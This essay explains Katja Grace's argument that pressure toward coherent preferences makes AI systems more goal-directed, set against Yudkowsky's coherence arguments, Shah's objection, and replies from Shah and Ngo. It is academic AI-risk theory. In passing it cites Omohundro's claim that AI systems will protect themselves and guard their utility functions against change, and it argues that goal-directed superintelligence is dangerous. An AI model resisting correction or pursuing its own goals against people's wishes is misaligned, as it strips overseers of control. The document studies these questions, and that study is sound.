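# Katja Grace's argument that coherence arguments create a force toward goal-directed behavior

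## The dispute before Grace: Yudkowsky's case and Shah's objection

Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* is an essay on whether advanced artificial intelligence will tend to pursue goals. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, published it on its website on 25 March 2021, and it appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong a day later. Grace claims that an agent whose preferences conflict is under some pressure to make them consistent, and that this pressure will probably make the agent more goal-directed, although logic alone does not require an intelligent system to have goals.

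In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that any agent that does not throw away things it values must look from the outside as though it maximizes expected utility. Some people took this as a reason to expect dangerous, goal-driven machines. Rohin Shah argued in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018) that this conclusion does not follow. Grace's argument is a response to Shah's objection.

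### Expected utility and the lost penny

To maximize expected utility is to choose the option with the highest average score, given one consistent set of scores for outcomes and one consistent set of probabilities. In symbols, an option *a* is worth

EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *o*, P(o | a) is the probability of an outcome if the agent takes the option, and u(o) is its score, or utility. Suppose an agent values an orange at two apples and a plum at half an apple. Somebody asks for one apple and offers a coin flip in return, an orange on heads and three plums on tails. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.75 apples, so the agent should hand over its apple.

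This formula appears in many textbooks. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, asks why a machine should follow a formula just because it is in textbooks, and he begins his answer with an example about pizza.

Suppose a man prefers onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. No set of scores fits these preferences, because onion would have to score higher than itself. The preferences can also lose him money. If he is about to get a slice of mushroom, he might pay a penny to have pineapple instead. Before it arrives, someone offers him onion in its place at no charge, and he accepts because he likes onion better. He then accepts a free swap from onion to mushroom for the same reason, which leaves him with the slice he was originally going to get and one penny less.

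The seller can repeat the cycle, taking a penny each time. A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with what it had and less money. The man is also following a dominated strategy, meaning that some available alternative is never worse and is better in at least one case. Here the alternative is to make no trades and keep the penny. Yudkowsky notes that the argument gives no reason to prefer any one of the six strict rankings of the three toppings, since all of them would save the penny. It also depends on the man preferring to have a penny than not, and on his liking pineapple enough to pay a penny for it. For readers who find a penny too trivial, Yudkowsky suggests thinking of it as the time the man wasted moving slices in a circle.

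An agent is coherent if its preferences and beliefs fit expected utility maximization. A coherence argument is an argument that an incoherent agent will, in some situation, do worse by its own standards than it could have. *Coherence theorems*, an entry on Arbital, the reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote his essay, describes the common form of theorems in this area: it must be possible to view the agent as consistent in some respect, or it suffers some penalty.

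Yudkowsky's case gets its strength from people whose choices look sensible, more than from a man with circular tastes in pizza. One example is Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million and many ways to spend it. Training nurses in hygiene costs $10,000 and will save an expected 100 lives; a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and will save three; a liver transplant costs $1 million and will save one child. Robert cares only about the number of lives saved, not money. If he saves as many people as the budget allows, there must be some price per life, say $500,000, below which he took every option and above which he took none, leaving aside options too big for the remaining budget. If no price fits his choices, he could have saved more people with the same money. Such a price describes Robert's choices even if he has never thought of it or finds the idea repugnant.

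The same reasoning applies when there is no single resource to count. Alice has eight apples and one orange. She trades the eight apples for two oranges, then one orange for two apples, then another orange for three apples, and finishes with five apples and one orange. She bought oranges at four apples each and sold them at two and three. However much she values oranges, she would have done better not to trade, as long as she values apples at all.

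Probabilities that don't add up to 1 can similarly lead an agent to accept bad trades or refuse good ones. An agent that assigns 60% to heads and 70% to tails will value a promise of 0.8 apples whichever way the coin lands at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it will trade a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8. If its probabilities for all possible results add up to only 0.9, it will value a guaranteed 1.1 apples at 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 apples and refuse to trade one apple for them.

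Most people go wrong in the Allais paradox. Most subjects choose a certain $1 million over a 90% chance of $5 million, but also choose a 45% chance of $5 million over a 50% chance of $1 million. No single set of scores can produce both choices. If winning nothing scores zero, the first choice means that u($1 million) is greater than 0.9 × u($5 million). Halving both sides gives 0.5 × u($1 million) greater than 0.45 × u($5 million), which is the reverse of the second choice.

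Yudkowsky shows how the contradiction can lose a person money. A switch is set to A, the certain million, and can be moved to B, the 90% chance of five million. A coin toss will decide whether the person gets to play at all. Before the toss, the person faces the second pair of gambles, prefers B, and pays a penny to move the switch. If the coin allows play, the person then faces the first pair, prefers A, and pays another penny to move it back. If the coin rules out play, the first penny was wasted. In either case, the person would have done better to leave the switch alone.

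Yudkowsky describes these examples as "intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist", not as proof. For a proof, he points to the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem. By this theorem, any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some starting beliefs or loses to a rule that does. He admits that he cannot reduce it to a simple demonstration. (A 2023 essay, *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem establishes what people want coherence theorems to establish.) Yudkowsky is persuaded because many separate results, with different assumptions, arrive at the same structure, and no rival theory of choice has comparable support.

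He also grants that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. A very capable machine might still have circular preferences somewhere, but people would be unlikely to find them, so for their purposes they may as well treat the machine as coherent.

### From coherence to danger

None of this yet concerns risk. To get there one has to add premises, and Grace reconstructs the full argument in five steps, with the warning that she is making no claim about her own beliefs:

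1. Whatever an agent cares about, it does best to give those things consistent numerical values and maximize the expected sum. Otherwise it will, in at least some situations, make choices that are worse by its own lights.
2. Advanced AI will tend to do better things rather than worse things by its own lights, because its makers, its own efforts and the selection pressure on it all push toward good choices.
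3. Therefore advanced AI will roughly maximize expected utility. It will be coherent up to the point where more coherence is not worth the cost, and probably coherent enough that people cannot anticipate its lapses.
4. Maximizing expected utility is much the same as being goal-directed, since the agent is pursuing whatever it scores highly.
5. Highly intelligent goal-directed agents are dangerous. They will be better than people at getting what they want, and what they want may not be what people want.

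Grace has reservations even about the start of the argument, and says in a footnote that she has not yet seen watertight versions of the coherence arguments. In another footnote, on step 4, she notes that a "goal" suggests one outcome that the agent puts ahead of all others, while a utility function ranks every outcome. She thinks the difference matters little here. That seems right, because a machine that tries to get as high as it can on a long ranking is no less worrying than one that pursues only the top outcome.

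How one reads Yudkowsky matters more. On a bold reading, one can infer that a machine is goal-directed just from knowing that it is very capable. On a modest reading, the argument applies only to agents that already have goals. If such an agent pursues its goals well, expected utility maximization correctly describes how it pursues them.

Most of the essay supports the modest reading. In its examples, Robert already wants to save lives and Alice already wants fruit. Yudkowsky's general statement is a conditional about any agent that we can view as "doing as well as qualitatively possible at anything", and he repeats that the theorems do not settle which things to value. But his conclusion describes how a sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would look to us by default without restating the condition that it must want something, so a reader could come away with the bold claim in good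 faith.

The modest reading is enough for step 1, which starts from "whatever an agent cares about". But then the argument covers only machines that care about something, and its proponents must give a separate reason to think that advanced AI will. The bold reading would make that reason unnecessary. Shah is objecting to the bold reading, as he confirmed in a 2021 comment on Grace's essay.

### Shah's objection

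Shah accepts much of Yudkowsky's argument. He agrees that people should not expect to notice incoherence in a machine much smarter than they are, because the machine could notice it too, so it will look to them like an expected utility maximizer. But Shah argues that they can't infer anything from this about what the machine will do.

To see why, take an agent's whole policy: the rule that fixes, for every universe-history, which action the agent takes next. A universe-history is everything that has happened up to a given moment. Now define a utility function over histories and actions:

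U(h, a) = 1 if the policy takes action *a* after history *h*, and 0 otherwise.

An agent that follows the policy collects 1 at every step. Over T steps it collects T, and an agent that departs from the policy k times collects T − k. The policy therefore maximizes U. Since the construction uses no fact about which policy it is, the same goes for every policy there could be. (The number of steps must not depend on what the agent does, or it might pay to depart once and go on collecting for longer. One can close that gap by setting U to 0 for good after the first departure.)

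Shah considers whether his argument proves too much by leaving the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, the best-known result in the area, without content. The theorem shows that an agent acts as if it maximized expected utility whenever its preferences among lotteries (gambles with known probabilities) obey a few axioms. Most of the axioms concern lotteries. In a world where each action leads to one known history, they require only that preferences be transitive, so an agent that prefers X to Y and Y to Z must prefer X to Z. An observer who watches the agent bring about one history can always put that history at the top of a transitive ranking. The theorem still shows an agent with probabilities and a complete, consistent ranking of outcomes how to choose under uncertainty. But if "outcomes" are whole histories, it gives an observer no grounds for expecting one kind of behavior over another.

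If the man in the pizza example ranks histories, keeping his mushroom slice is a different outcome from paying a penny for pineapple, then trading through onion back to mushroom. He looked foolish because the two outcomes seemed the same. But he may prefer the second, in which case the penny bought him something he wanted.

Shah gives three examples of agents that maximize a utility function of this kind without being goal-directed: a robot that constantly twitches, an agent that always picks the action whose name starts with the letter "A", and an agent that follows a fixed list pairing each possible history with a randomly generated action. He does not formally define "goal-directed", so his claim is that none of these agents intuitively seems to be pursuing a goal. Nobody can exploit them, either. It is hard to say what it would mean to cheat the twitching robot, since it does not seem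 to have preferences in the everyday sense.

One could define the robot as preferring whichever history it would choose if it had plenty of time to think. Shah replies that the same definition would give preferences to a thermostat or a rock, and that anyone who says a rock cannot "choose" must explain what choosing is in a way that includes the AI but not the rock.

Shah does not see why such agents must be too stupid to matter. A twitching robot might contain machinery that predicts the future very accurately and works out how to bring about all sorts of outcomes, without any of this affecting its twitching. Such a robot would be strange but not contradictory, and it seems fair to call it intelligent. Anyone who disagrees is probably defining intelligence to include having goals. The question is then whether people need to build machines that are intelligent in that sense, or could build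 something else that is as useful and less risky.

Shah's objection undermines step 4 of the five-step argument. If every possible behavior maximizes expected utility, and only some behavior is goal-directed, then maximizing expected utility does not imply being goal-directed. Shah goes on to trace several familiar worries about AI back to goals. Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives*, a standard source for the idea that AI systems will protect themselves and guard their utility functions against change, begins by defining an AI as a system that has goals. Similarly, a slightly wrong utility function threatens catastrophe when the error concerns some high-level thing that a system is pursuing across the whole world, which is true of only a small and special class of functions. If a function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to others, and mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which somebody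 needlessly stubs a toe, the error leads only to a sore toe.

People who cite Shah for the view that AI will not have goals have misread him. He agrees "wholeheartedly" that nobody would build the twitching genius, and the next post in his series presents a separate argument that humans are particularly likely to build goal-directed agents. He also expects an agent with an explicitly represented utility function to be goal-driven most of the time, because a function that somebody can write down has to be fairly simple, and simple functions tend to produce goals. These are all claims about people, engineering or the structure of a particular machine. Shah objects to skipping such claims and deriving goals from the mathematics alone. AI Impacts later agreed in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) that the arguments do not imply that advanced AI must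 be coherent or goal-directed.

### World states and universe-histories

Shah's construction has an obvious weakness because it requires U to depend on the entire past and on the action itself. If utility can depend only on the state of the world at one moment, or more narrowly on the agent's resources, then U(h, a) is not an allowed utility function, and the money pump argument works again. If the man wants pennies, he is worse off with a mushroom slice and one penny less than with the slice and all his pennies, and the sequence of trades that got him there can't add utility to offset the loss.

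Yudkowsky judges every one of his examples by the lives, apples or cents at the end, and does not ask whether Alice enjoyed the trading. He also uses Omohundro's example of a traveler who would rather be in Berkeley than San Francisco, in San Jose than Berkeley, and in San Francisco than San Jose, and who therefore wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. The rides are a waste if all that matters is which city the traveler is in. Grace, restating Shah's view, gives the example of somebody who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The airline has not money-pumped this passenger, who wanted to go to Paris for a bit and come back.

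So the reply shows that coherence does constrain behavior once we know what kind of thing the agent cares about. Shah answers that this knowledge is an added assumption. No coherence theorem requires a utility function over snapshots, and he sees no reason to assume that an AI system will have one. Even people care about things that snapshots leave out. For example, a climber who wants to have walked up the mountain would not be satisfied with a helicopter ride, though the view from the top is the same.

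Assuming that the agent has preferences over snapshots of the world would not be enough. An agent that is indifferent between all states of the world also maximizes expected utility whatever it does, since every option has the same score. To make Alice's trades a mistake, Yudkowsky has to say that apples have some positive value to her. A defender of the five steps therefore has to assume, without support from the theorems, that the AI cares about states or resources and that it wants some of them more than others. An AI like that is already a fair way toward having goals.

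There may well be good grounds for both. An AI trained or designed to earn money will presumably come to treat a lost dollar as a loss. But the strength of this argument depends on facts about how people build machines, and Shah allows arguments of that kind.

Shah's construction shows that an observer can always write down a utility function that the twitching robot's behavior maximizes, but not that the robot has the preferences this function describes. If the robot has real preferences and they conflict with one another, the function misdescribes them even though it fits every twitch. Grace's answer to Shah begins from that possibility.

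## Grace's argument: conflicting preferences create pressure to change

Grace grants that Shah's objection "sounded tight". She disputes its inference that, because any behavior is consistent with maximizing expected utility, knowing that an agent does so tells us nothing about how it will behave. She does not think the dispute is only about the meaning of "goal-directed". If the term covered all behavior, calling a machine goal-directed would not be a warning, since plenty of possible behavior is not dangerous.

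Grace uses "goal-directed" in what she takes to be Shah's sense, which she marks with the subscript "Rohin" to distinguish it from others. In this sense, a machine is goal-directed if people would ordinarily recognize it as pursuing a goal. Such a machine behaves similarly across situations and gathers resources, and it doesn't flop around on the floor or always take the option labeled "A". Grace has some reservations about this usage because she also sees some appeal in applying the phrase to anything that pursues goals in the most basic sense.

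### Logic, probability and what is inside

Grace's first reply is that Shah argues about what follows logically from coherence, when what matters is whether coherence makes some behaviors more likely and others less. Shah's construction shows that coherence alone never reduces the probability of a behavior to zero, which Grace thinks "is hardly saying anything". Suppose that one in ten of the machines people might otherwise build would twitch aimlessly, and that pressure toward coherence cut this to one in a million. Shah's construction would still be valid, since twitching would still be possible, but the pressure would have made it much less likely.

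This reply does not get far by itself, as Grace sees, because a defender of Shah can restate his point in terms of probability. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a behavior *b*, given that the agent is coherent (C), is

P(b | C) = P(C | b) × P(b) / P(C).

If every behavior counts as coherent, then P(C | b) and P(C) both equal 1, and P(b | C) equals P(b). Learning that the agent is coherent would then not change what we expect it to do. Grace does not use the formula, but she anticipates this objection, and in her second reply she in effect denies that P(C | b) is always 1.

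Whether an agent is coherent depends on its actual preferences and beliefs as well as its behavior. Coherence arguments restrict combinations of behavior and internal state, so two agents could behave identically even though only one is coherent.

Grace takes the twitching robot from *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, names it Alex, and supposes that it has actual preferences and beliefs. If those preferences do not favor this exact series of twitches, and Alex has the self-awareness and the means to correct itself, it will do so and move differently. An observer who had assumed that Alex just wanted to twitch that way would have been wrong, and would predict its future behavior badly.

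This argument assumes that an agent has something inside it that can be called "preferences". People often define preferences by behavior, and on that definition Alex cannot prefer anything other than what it does. Grace responds by comparing two parked cars, each with a couple inside. One couple is enjoying sitting in the car. In the other car, one partner is set on climbing a mountain, the other is set on swimming in the sea, and neither will give way. Neither car is moving, so their behavior is the same. But the first will probably stay where it is, while the second will hopefully drive off once the couple settles the argument.

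The example shows that identical behavior can have different causes and that the causes affect what happens next. It is less clear that the example applies to a single machine, because the conflicted car contains two people with ordinary preferences, which are easy to identify. Grace answers that a machine's behavior also comes from physical mechanisms, which can conflict in a way that motivates change. She does not say how to recognize such a conflict in a machine, and Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected in a comment on her post that she never properly defines the internal preferences she relies on.

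Her other evidence comes from people, who notice conflicts among their own preferences and try to resolve them. An experiment published the following year supports her. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, paid subjects to report which axioms of rational choice they wanted their decisions to satisfy. The subjects then chose between lotteries, and those whose choices broke an axiom they had endorsed got a chance to reconsider. Many revised their choices to fit the axiom. If preferences were only choices, it would be hard to say what these people were correcting. But the experimenters had pointed out the conflict, which a person may never notice in ordinary life.

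Grace allows that Shah may have meant only that a coherent agent without goals is logically possible, so people could build one if they tried hard enough, and she agrees with that. She is arguing against people who apply his essay more widely, to the question of whether advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed, including when nobody intended it to be.

### Three ways for the pressure to act

Grace argues that incentives can make an agent more coherent. Coherence arguments are mathematics, and won't themselves "fly in from the platonic realm" to change anyone. She sees three ways incentives might work. The agent may have reason to reform its own conflicting preferences. Its designers may have reason to make it more coherent, or a process that selects for success may favor coherence. And coherent agents may have an advantage when they compete with incoherent ones. None of this requires anyone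 to know the theorems. This is why Grace mostly speaks of "forces" or "incentives" for coherence, which this report calls coherence pressure.

Grace develops only the route through the agent itself. She expects the other two to be similar but says she hasn't thought them through.

*Agency and Coherence*, a short essay labelled "spitballing", quotes Yudkowsky on how training affects a system that trades five apples for something on Monday, trades that for two oranges on Tuesday, and then trades the oranges for four apples. The system loses an apple each round. A training process that removes such losses makes the system's parts consistent with one another, even though no part checks the whole for consistency.

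The same essay illustrates competition with a population of self-copying agents that have random reflexes, each of which turns one situation into another. Many of the agents go in circles, turning A into B, B into C and C back into A. An agent that never circles back is better at reaching any given situation, and if that situation helps it reproduce, selection will favor its reflexes. At first, an incoherent agent loses only when it stumbles into a trap, but once coherent agents exist, they will set traps on purpose. The essay adds that most machine-learning systems train without rivals trying to exploit them, and so face a weaker version of this pressure.

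This is a thought experiment, and it leaves out the resources that coherence requires. One reader of *Agency and Coherence* compared an agent that is always coherent and takes one unit of time per step with an agent that takes only 0.99 units but makes a mistake on 1% of its steps. If a single mistake loses the race, the faster agent wins only by making none. Its chance of doing so over 68 steps is 0.99^68, or about 50.5%, so it wins more often than not in any race of up to 68 steps. The reader conceded that the calculation changes once coherent agents start exploiting incoherent ones.

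### The assistant that overpays for a gym

Grace's most realistic example is Assistant-Bot, an AI assistant arranging a gym membership for its user. It offers to buy a membership for $5 a week, then agrees to upgrade to a $7 membership that is the same except that it adds morning classes. Finally, it accepts a discount of $1 a week for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 a week and cannot go to the morning classes. The $5 membership also lacked the classes, but it had no restriction to evenings and would have cost $52 less over a year.

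As Shah would point out, an observer can excuse all this. Grace suggests that the bot might prefer this exact sequence of actions to any other, or like talking to the gym's sales bot, or like agreeing to things. She also suggests that it might prefer prices whose prime factors have a larger sum. (That one doesn't quite work. The factors of 6 are 2 and 3, which add up to 5, so a bot with this taste would have stayed at $7.)

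But suppose the bot has more ordinary motives. It wants its user to have money and a gym membership, a better one if possible, but it weighs these against each other differently from one comparison to the next. No single value for the morning classes fits both of its choices. When it paid $2 for the upgrade, it treated the classes as worth at least $2 a week. When it took the discount, it gave up the classes and all other daytime use of the gym for $1, so it treated the whole package as worth at most $1.

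Grace argues that this gives the bot a reason to change, because its overall policy is to give away money for nothing, and it prefers money to nothing. If the policy comes from something like preferences, she says, the natural way to change it is to make those preferences more coherent. The bot's makers and users have a similar reason to fix it, if they also like money and can make changes.

Any consistent value for the classes would solve the problem. If the bot settles on more than $2 a week, it will take the upgrade and refuse the discount, and the user will pay $7 and go to the classes. If it settles on less than $2, it will refuse the upgrade, and the user will pay $5 or less. In both cases, the user avoids paying $6 for evenings only. The arithmetic therefore gives the bot a reason to change but doesn't determine which way. Grace says in a footnote that there may be no well-defined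 "right" way for an agent to correct incoherent preferences. She also doubts there whether an incoherent agent should necessarily want to reform at all, but assumes for the post that it should.

### From coherence to goals

So far, Grace has argued that an agent with conflicting preferences is under some pressure to change. She still has to show that the change will tend to make it more goal-directed. Shah could accept the gym example and reply that a coherent agent might do anything, so pressure toward coherence doesn't favor any particular behavior. Grace is more tentative from here on, saying that the subject is too big to investigate properly in the post and offering four "initially plausible" hypotheses.

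Grace's first point is that an agent that becomes more coherent will usually end up much like it was before, only less conflicted. She imagines a creature that is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one. If it is equally indifferent to trading in the other direction, it might give fifteen blue balls for a red one, trade the red one back for ten, and end up with five fewer blue balls. She thinks the creature is more likely to settle on a fixed value of twelve blue balls than to develop a passion for one particular sequence of red and blue choices, for red squares, or for riding a dolphin. With that fixed value, it will refuse both trades and otherwise carry on as before.

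The other hypotheses depend most on this one, and it has the least argument behind it. Grace relies on the reader finding the dolphin example absurd. That is reasonable for small repairs, since an agent fixing one inconsistency has no evident reason to replace all its preferences. But she also says that the result will depend on how the agent detects and resolves problems, and on what its so-called preferences are in the first place. They can't be consistent numerical values, or there would be nothing to reform. They might be comparisons between pairs of things, which can run in a circle, rules that pair situations with actions, or noisy feelings about options combined with a few prohibitions. It is easy to see how an agent unsure about the price of a ball would settle on a number in the middle, but harder to say which coherent preferences would be closest to a mix of feelings and prohibitions.

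The hypothesis also does not cover every odd set of preferences. A creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days is not incoherent, and Grace agrees that it faces no obvious internal pressure to change. Its owner might still create pressure. If you refuse to pay $13 for a red ball, and your AI then buys you one for $15 because it is Tuesday, the two of you together could have done better. In the AI Impacts summary page she wrote two weeks after the post, Grace is more doubtful about such cases, because the owner already wants the AI's preferences to match their own and it is not clear that a wish for coherence adds anything.

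Grace's second hypothesis, which she argues for more fully, is that more coherent strategies waste less and so are more forcefully goal-directed on average. An agent that sometimes pushes for an outcome and sometimes against it changes the world less than one that always pushes the same way. Two people who take turns driving and want to go to different places will not get as far in any direction as either would alone. A company that rotates through three chief executives with different ideas will expand into textiles one week and cut everything outside its main business the next, even if none of them is trying to thwart the others.

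This seems right for agents that are pursuing something. We can conclude little from it about coherent agents in general, since an agent that is indifferent to everything wastes nothing but doesn't pursue any goal. Grace therefore also needs her first hypothesis, and she combines the two into a third, that becoming more coherent will generally make an individual agent more goal-directed, rather than raising the average while leaving each agent about as likely to become less goal-directed as more. The creature that settles on twelve blue balls is nearly the same as before but slightly less wasteful, so it is probably more goal-directed. If it had come to want a dolphin ride instead, in a world full of balls with no dolphins in reach, it might have become much less goal-directed despite being more coherent.

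The fourth hypothesis is that reform will rarely produce an agent like Shah's twitching robot. Grace thinks few starting points lead to an agent that wants to carry out one convoluted series of actions whatever the consequences, or that values exactly what was going to happen anyway. She expects such agents to be even rarer in practice, because AI systems with anything like preferences probably start out caring about things such as money, points and clicks. If the first hypothesis is true, they will end up caring about the same things more shrewdly. People could still build a twitching robot on purpose.

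Grace concludes from these hypotheses that coherence pressure favors goal-directedness, and so pushes "at least weakly toward risk". In her closing summary, she says the pressure toward coherence is real for any entity whose behavior does not fit its internal state. She presents its connection to goals as a guess, saying it "isn't clear, but seems likely".

### How far the argument reaches

Grace denies that her argument shows that advanced AI will tend to be goal-directed. An incentive can exist without anyone acting on it, and she does not know how strong this one is. It has evidently not been strong enough to make humans coherent in hundreds of thousands of years, as their choices in the Allais paradox show. She warns against drawing strong conclusions from the human case, because well-designed computers have quickly done things that took biological and cultural evolution that long, and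 how hard it is for an agent to reform depends on the machinery it has for doing so. Humans may also have been under pressure to seem incoherent, since hypocrisy can benefit a social animal.

The summary page from AI Impacts, dated 8 April 2021, lists four conditions for an agent to reform without outside help, and Assistant-Bot might fail any of them. First, the agent has to be able to detect the problem. Neither of the bot's decisions looks wrong alone, so it would have to compare the $2 it paid with the $1 it accepted, and it may not have easy access to its own valuations. Second, the realistic chance of loss has to be large enough for the agent to prioritize the problem, and a dollar a week may not be. Third, the prospect of loss has to motivate the agent to become coherent. The bot could instead reason that losing the dollar must be good, since it liked the exchanges that led there.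 Fourth, the agent has to be able to change its own preferences, which many machines cannot do. The page concludes that the pressure exists but may be so weak "as to be often irrelevant".

Grace says coherence arguments do not obviously apply to a system that has no preferences, only a tendency to behave in certain ways. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), her list of gaps in the case that AI threatens human survival, she describes a machine built from a huge number of reflexes, such as "if body is in hallway, move North". She expects such a machine could reliably tidy a house, but she sees "zero pressure" on it to become more coherent unless some of its reflexes happen to lead it to change itself.

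A system with only reflexes has no internal pressure to change, but selection can still act on it, as it does on the reflex-only, self-copying agents in *Agency and Coherence*. In her 2021 post, Grace expects that a mismatch between a machine's behavior and its makers' preferences will produce a force much like coherence pressure, and that competition will push systems to be consistent about the resources they need to survive. For example, the owner of a tidying machine that carries the same box up and down the stairs all day has a reason to replace it, even though the machine has no reason of its own to stop.

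Grace still lists the argument among her reasons to expect goal-directed AI. *Will advanced AI be agentic?*, an AI Impacts page she last edited in September 2024, says only that coherence arguments "may imply" a drift toward stronger goal-directedness in systems that already have some.

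## Does the pressure need an agent that already has goals?

In the comments under Grace's post, Shah replied that she had misunderstood the view he was arguing against. Her five-step reconstruction starts from "whatever an agent cares about". He thinks the argument "goes through fine" if an agent cares about things and those things are probably simpler than one exact series of twitches, but he says it then assumes goal-directedness from the beginning.

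Shah was objecting to the step from "this agent is superintelligent" to "it must care about things". He used to hear people argue fairly often that a superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality and therefore satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. They concluded that we can model it as maximizing expected utility, and that it will therefore seek whatever helps with almost any goal and kill us all. He links to a talk that gives this impression. The speaker mentions that the AI has "objects of concern", which introduces the goals, but a listener might not notice that this is an assumption.

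Shah thinks the assumption is reasonable, though less obvious than it looks, because it depends on how people build the system. He finds it plausible that a superintelligent expert system (a program that answers questions by applying stored rules) would not care about anything. He was also unsure whether GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, cared about anything. He did not expect his argument to change many people's estimates of whether AI will have goals. It should lower the confidence only of someone who had reasoned "VNM theorem, therefore 99%".

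### Weakly and strongly having goals

Grace answered with a distinction. An agent weakly has goals if it has some drive toward something, at least sometimes, so that outcomes play some part in its decisions. It strongly has goals if it pursues outcomes consistently and effectively, which she equates with maximizing expected utility. She then restated the argument in four steps:

1. By hypothesis, there will be superintelligent machines.
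2. They will weakly have goals.
3. Anything that weakly has goals has reason to reform and become an expected utility maximizer, which means strongly having goals.
4. Therefore there will be superintelligent machines that strongly have goals.

Shah confirmed that he was questioning step 2 and that step 3 made sense to him. A little probability, which neither of them used, shows how the two steps fit together. Anything that strongly has goals also weakly has them, so

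P(strong) = P(weak) × P(strong | weak).

Coherence pressure makes machines that weakly have goals more likely to go on to have them strongly. Suppose 80% of advanced machines would weakly have goals, and the pressure doubles the share of those that go on to have them strongly, from 25% to 50%. The share of all machines that strongly have goals then rises from 20% to 40%. If only 10% of machines weakly had goals, the same pressure would raise that share from 2.5% to 5%, and if none did, the pressure would make no difference.

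Grace later explained that she had misread Shah because she had always taken coherence arguments to cover only the move from weak goals to strong ones. When Shah denied that they lead to goals, she thought he was denying that move. She also thought he was starting from "any kind of agent". Because that group includes some agents the pressure would affect, she expected at least some shift in probability. Shah was asking what supports the first factor.

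The four steps offer little support for the claim that advanced machines will weakly have goals. Grace writes that they will "for various reasons", suggests that merely doing something might count, and adds that other arguments probably belong there. Merely doing something can't be enough, because a rock rolling downhill does something but has no reason to reform. On that reading, step 2 would be trivially true and step 3 would be false. Her definition in terms of outcomes affecting decisions is more useful, but it still needs an argument that advanced machines will meet it.

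Grace and Shah also seem to have been picturing different robots. Grace's example of an agent with weak goals twitches because it has flickering, conflicting urges toward different outcomes. It may well come to pursue some of those outcomes systematically. In a comment under his own essay, Shah had agreed to think of his twitching robot as a random number generator connected to motor controls, so it has no urges to reconcile.

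Grace described a gradient of goal-directedness, with a force pulling less goal-directed things up it. She thought the force was probably absent where there is no goal-directedness at all. She did not know whether it becomes substantial as soon as there is some, or stays weak until an agent is already close to the maximum. If it becomes substantial early, a machine with a few stray drives would tend to become much more goal-directed. If it stays weak, most machines would remain roughly as they were built. Shah agreed with this description and said he did not know how strong the effect was either. The summary page that AI Impacts published after the exchange accordingly says that the pressure applies "given some minimal initial level of goal-directedness". Shah read the page and said it looked good.

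Nobody has said how goal-directed an agent must be at the start for the pressure to act on it. A commenter under Shah's essay suggested that if an AI is even partly goal-directed, that part will tend to purge the rest, and wondered whether there could be theorems about the minimum needed. Shah thought this seemed right, but he was wary of talking about "parts" of an AI and said that a proof would need assumptions about the rest of the AI.

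Another reader, posting as A_Raybould, doubted that a single scale from weak to strong was the right model. People pursue several goals that they can't all maximize and often settle for a mixture, and obsession and addiction have not come to dominate intelligent life. This is compatible with coherence, since one utility function can give weight to many things, but it is a good reason not to assume that an agent under coherence pressure will become a fanatic.

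When Shah asked how to make his essay clearer, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggested changing "do not imply" in the title to "do not entail". Shah meant logical implication, but in ordinary speech "imply" is often a matter of probability. The essay is now called *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply from December 2019 that still has the old wording in its title, calls Shah's argument technically sound but says it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Even so, one commenter on Shah's essay calls its current title false and says it has led many people astray, while another says he will "happily defend it".

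### Ngo's objection: what are the preferences?

Richard Ngo, whom Grace lists in a footnote as agreeing with Shah, quotes her claim that anything that weakly has goals has reason to become an expected utility maximizer. He says he doesn't know what the claim means and doesn't think anyone else does either.

People worry about AI that pursues goals in the intuitive sense. The older coherence arguments were an attempt to make this idea precise by treating it as expected utility maximization. Shah then showed that if we define utility by behavior, every agent maximizes it, so expected utility maximization no longer distinguishes the agents people were worried about from any others. Grace responded by asking how likely machines are to become coherent. Ngo thinks we first need to explain what it would mean for a real machine to be coherent.

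Grace says that coherence depends on the preferences and beliefs inside an agent. But in a footnote, she suggests that an aspect of the agent may count as a preference if, in many different situations, it leads the agent to act in favor of some outcomes over others. Ngo points out that this again defines preferences by behavior, which leaves Grace open to Shah's original criticism. The twitching robot's motor circuit reliably produces twitches, so it could be said to favor histories that contain them. Requiring this in many different situations doesn't exclude the robot, because Shah's construction already covers what it would do after every possible history. By this test, the robot already has coherent preferences and nothing to reform.

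In the same footnote, Grace suspects that "preferences" may be a misleading word for what an incoherent agent has, since it does not add up to a ranking. She is inclined to call them "decision criteria", such as "given X and Y, choose X" and "given Y and Z, choose Y", which leave open what the agent does when choosing between X and Z. But we can't work out from a list of such rules what would count as a loss for the agent. To say that the gym assistant wastes money by its own standards, we have to treat its rule about prices as what it wants and its rules about upgrades and discounts as mistakes. A person can tell us which of their choices they regard as mistakes, but for a machine, somebody would have to explain what makes one rule a desire and another an error.

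Ngo has some sympathy for Grace here. He thinks preferences are hard to define without referring to behavior, because cognitive science is not yet advanced enough. But he objects that theorems about expected utility in a few restricted settings make people think the concept is much better defined for real agents than it is. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, for instance, concerns hypothetical choices between lotteries at a single moment, while a working machine makes one choice after another in circumstances that never repeat exactly.

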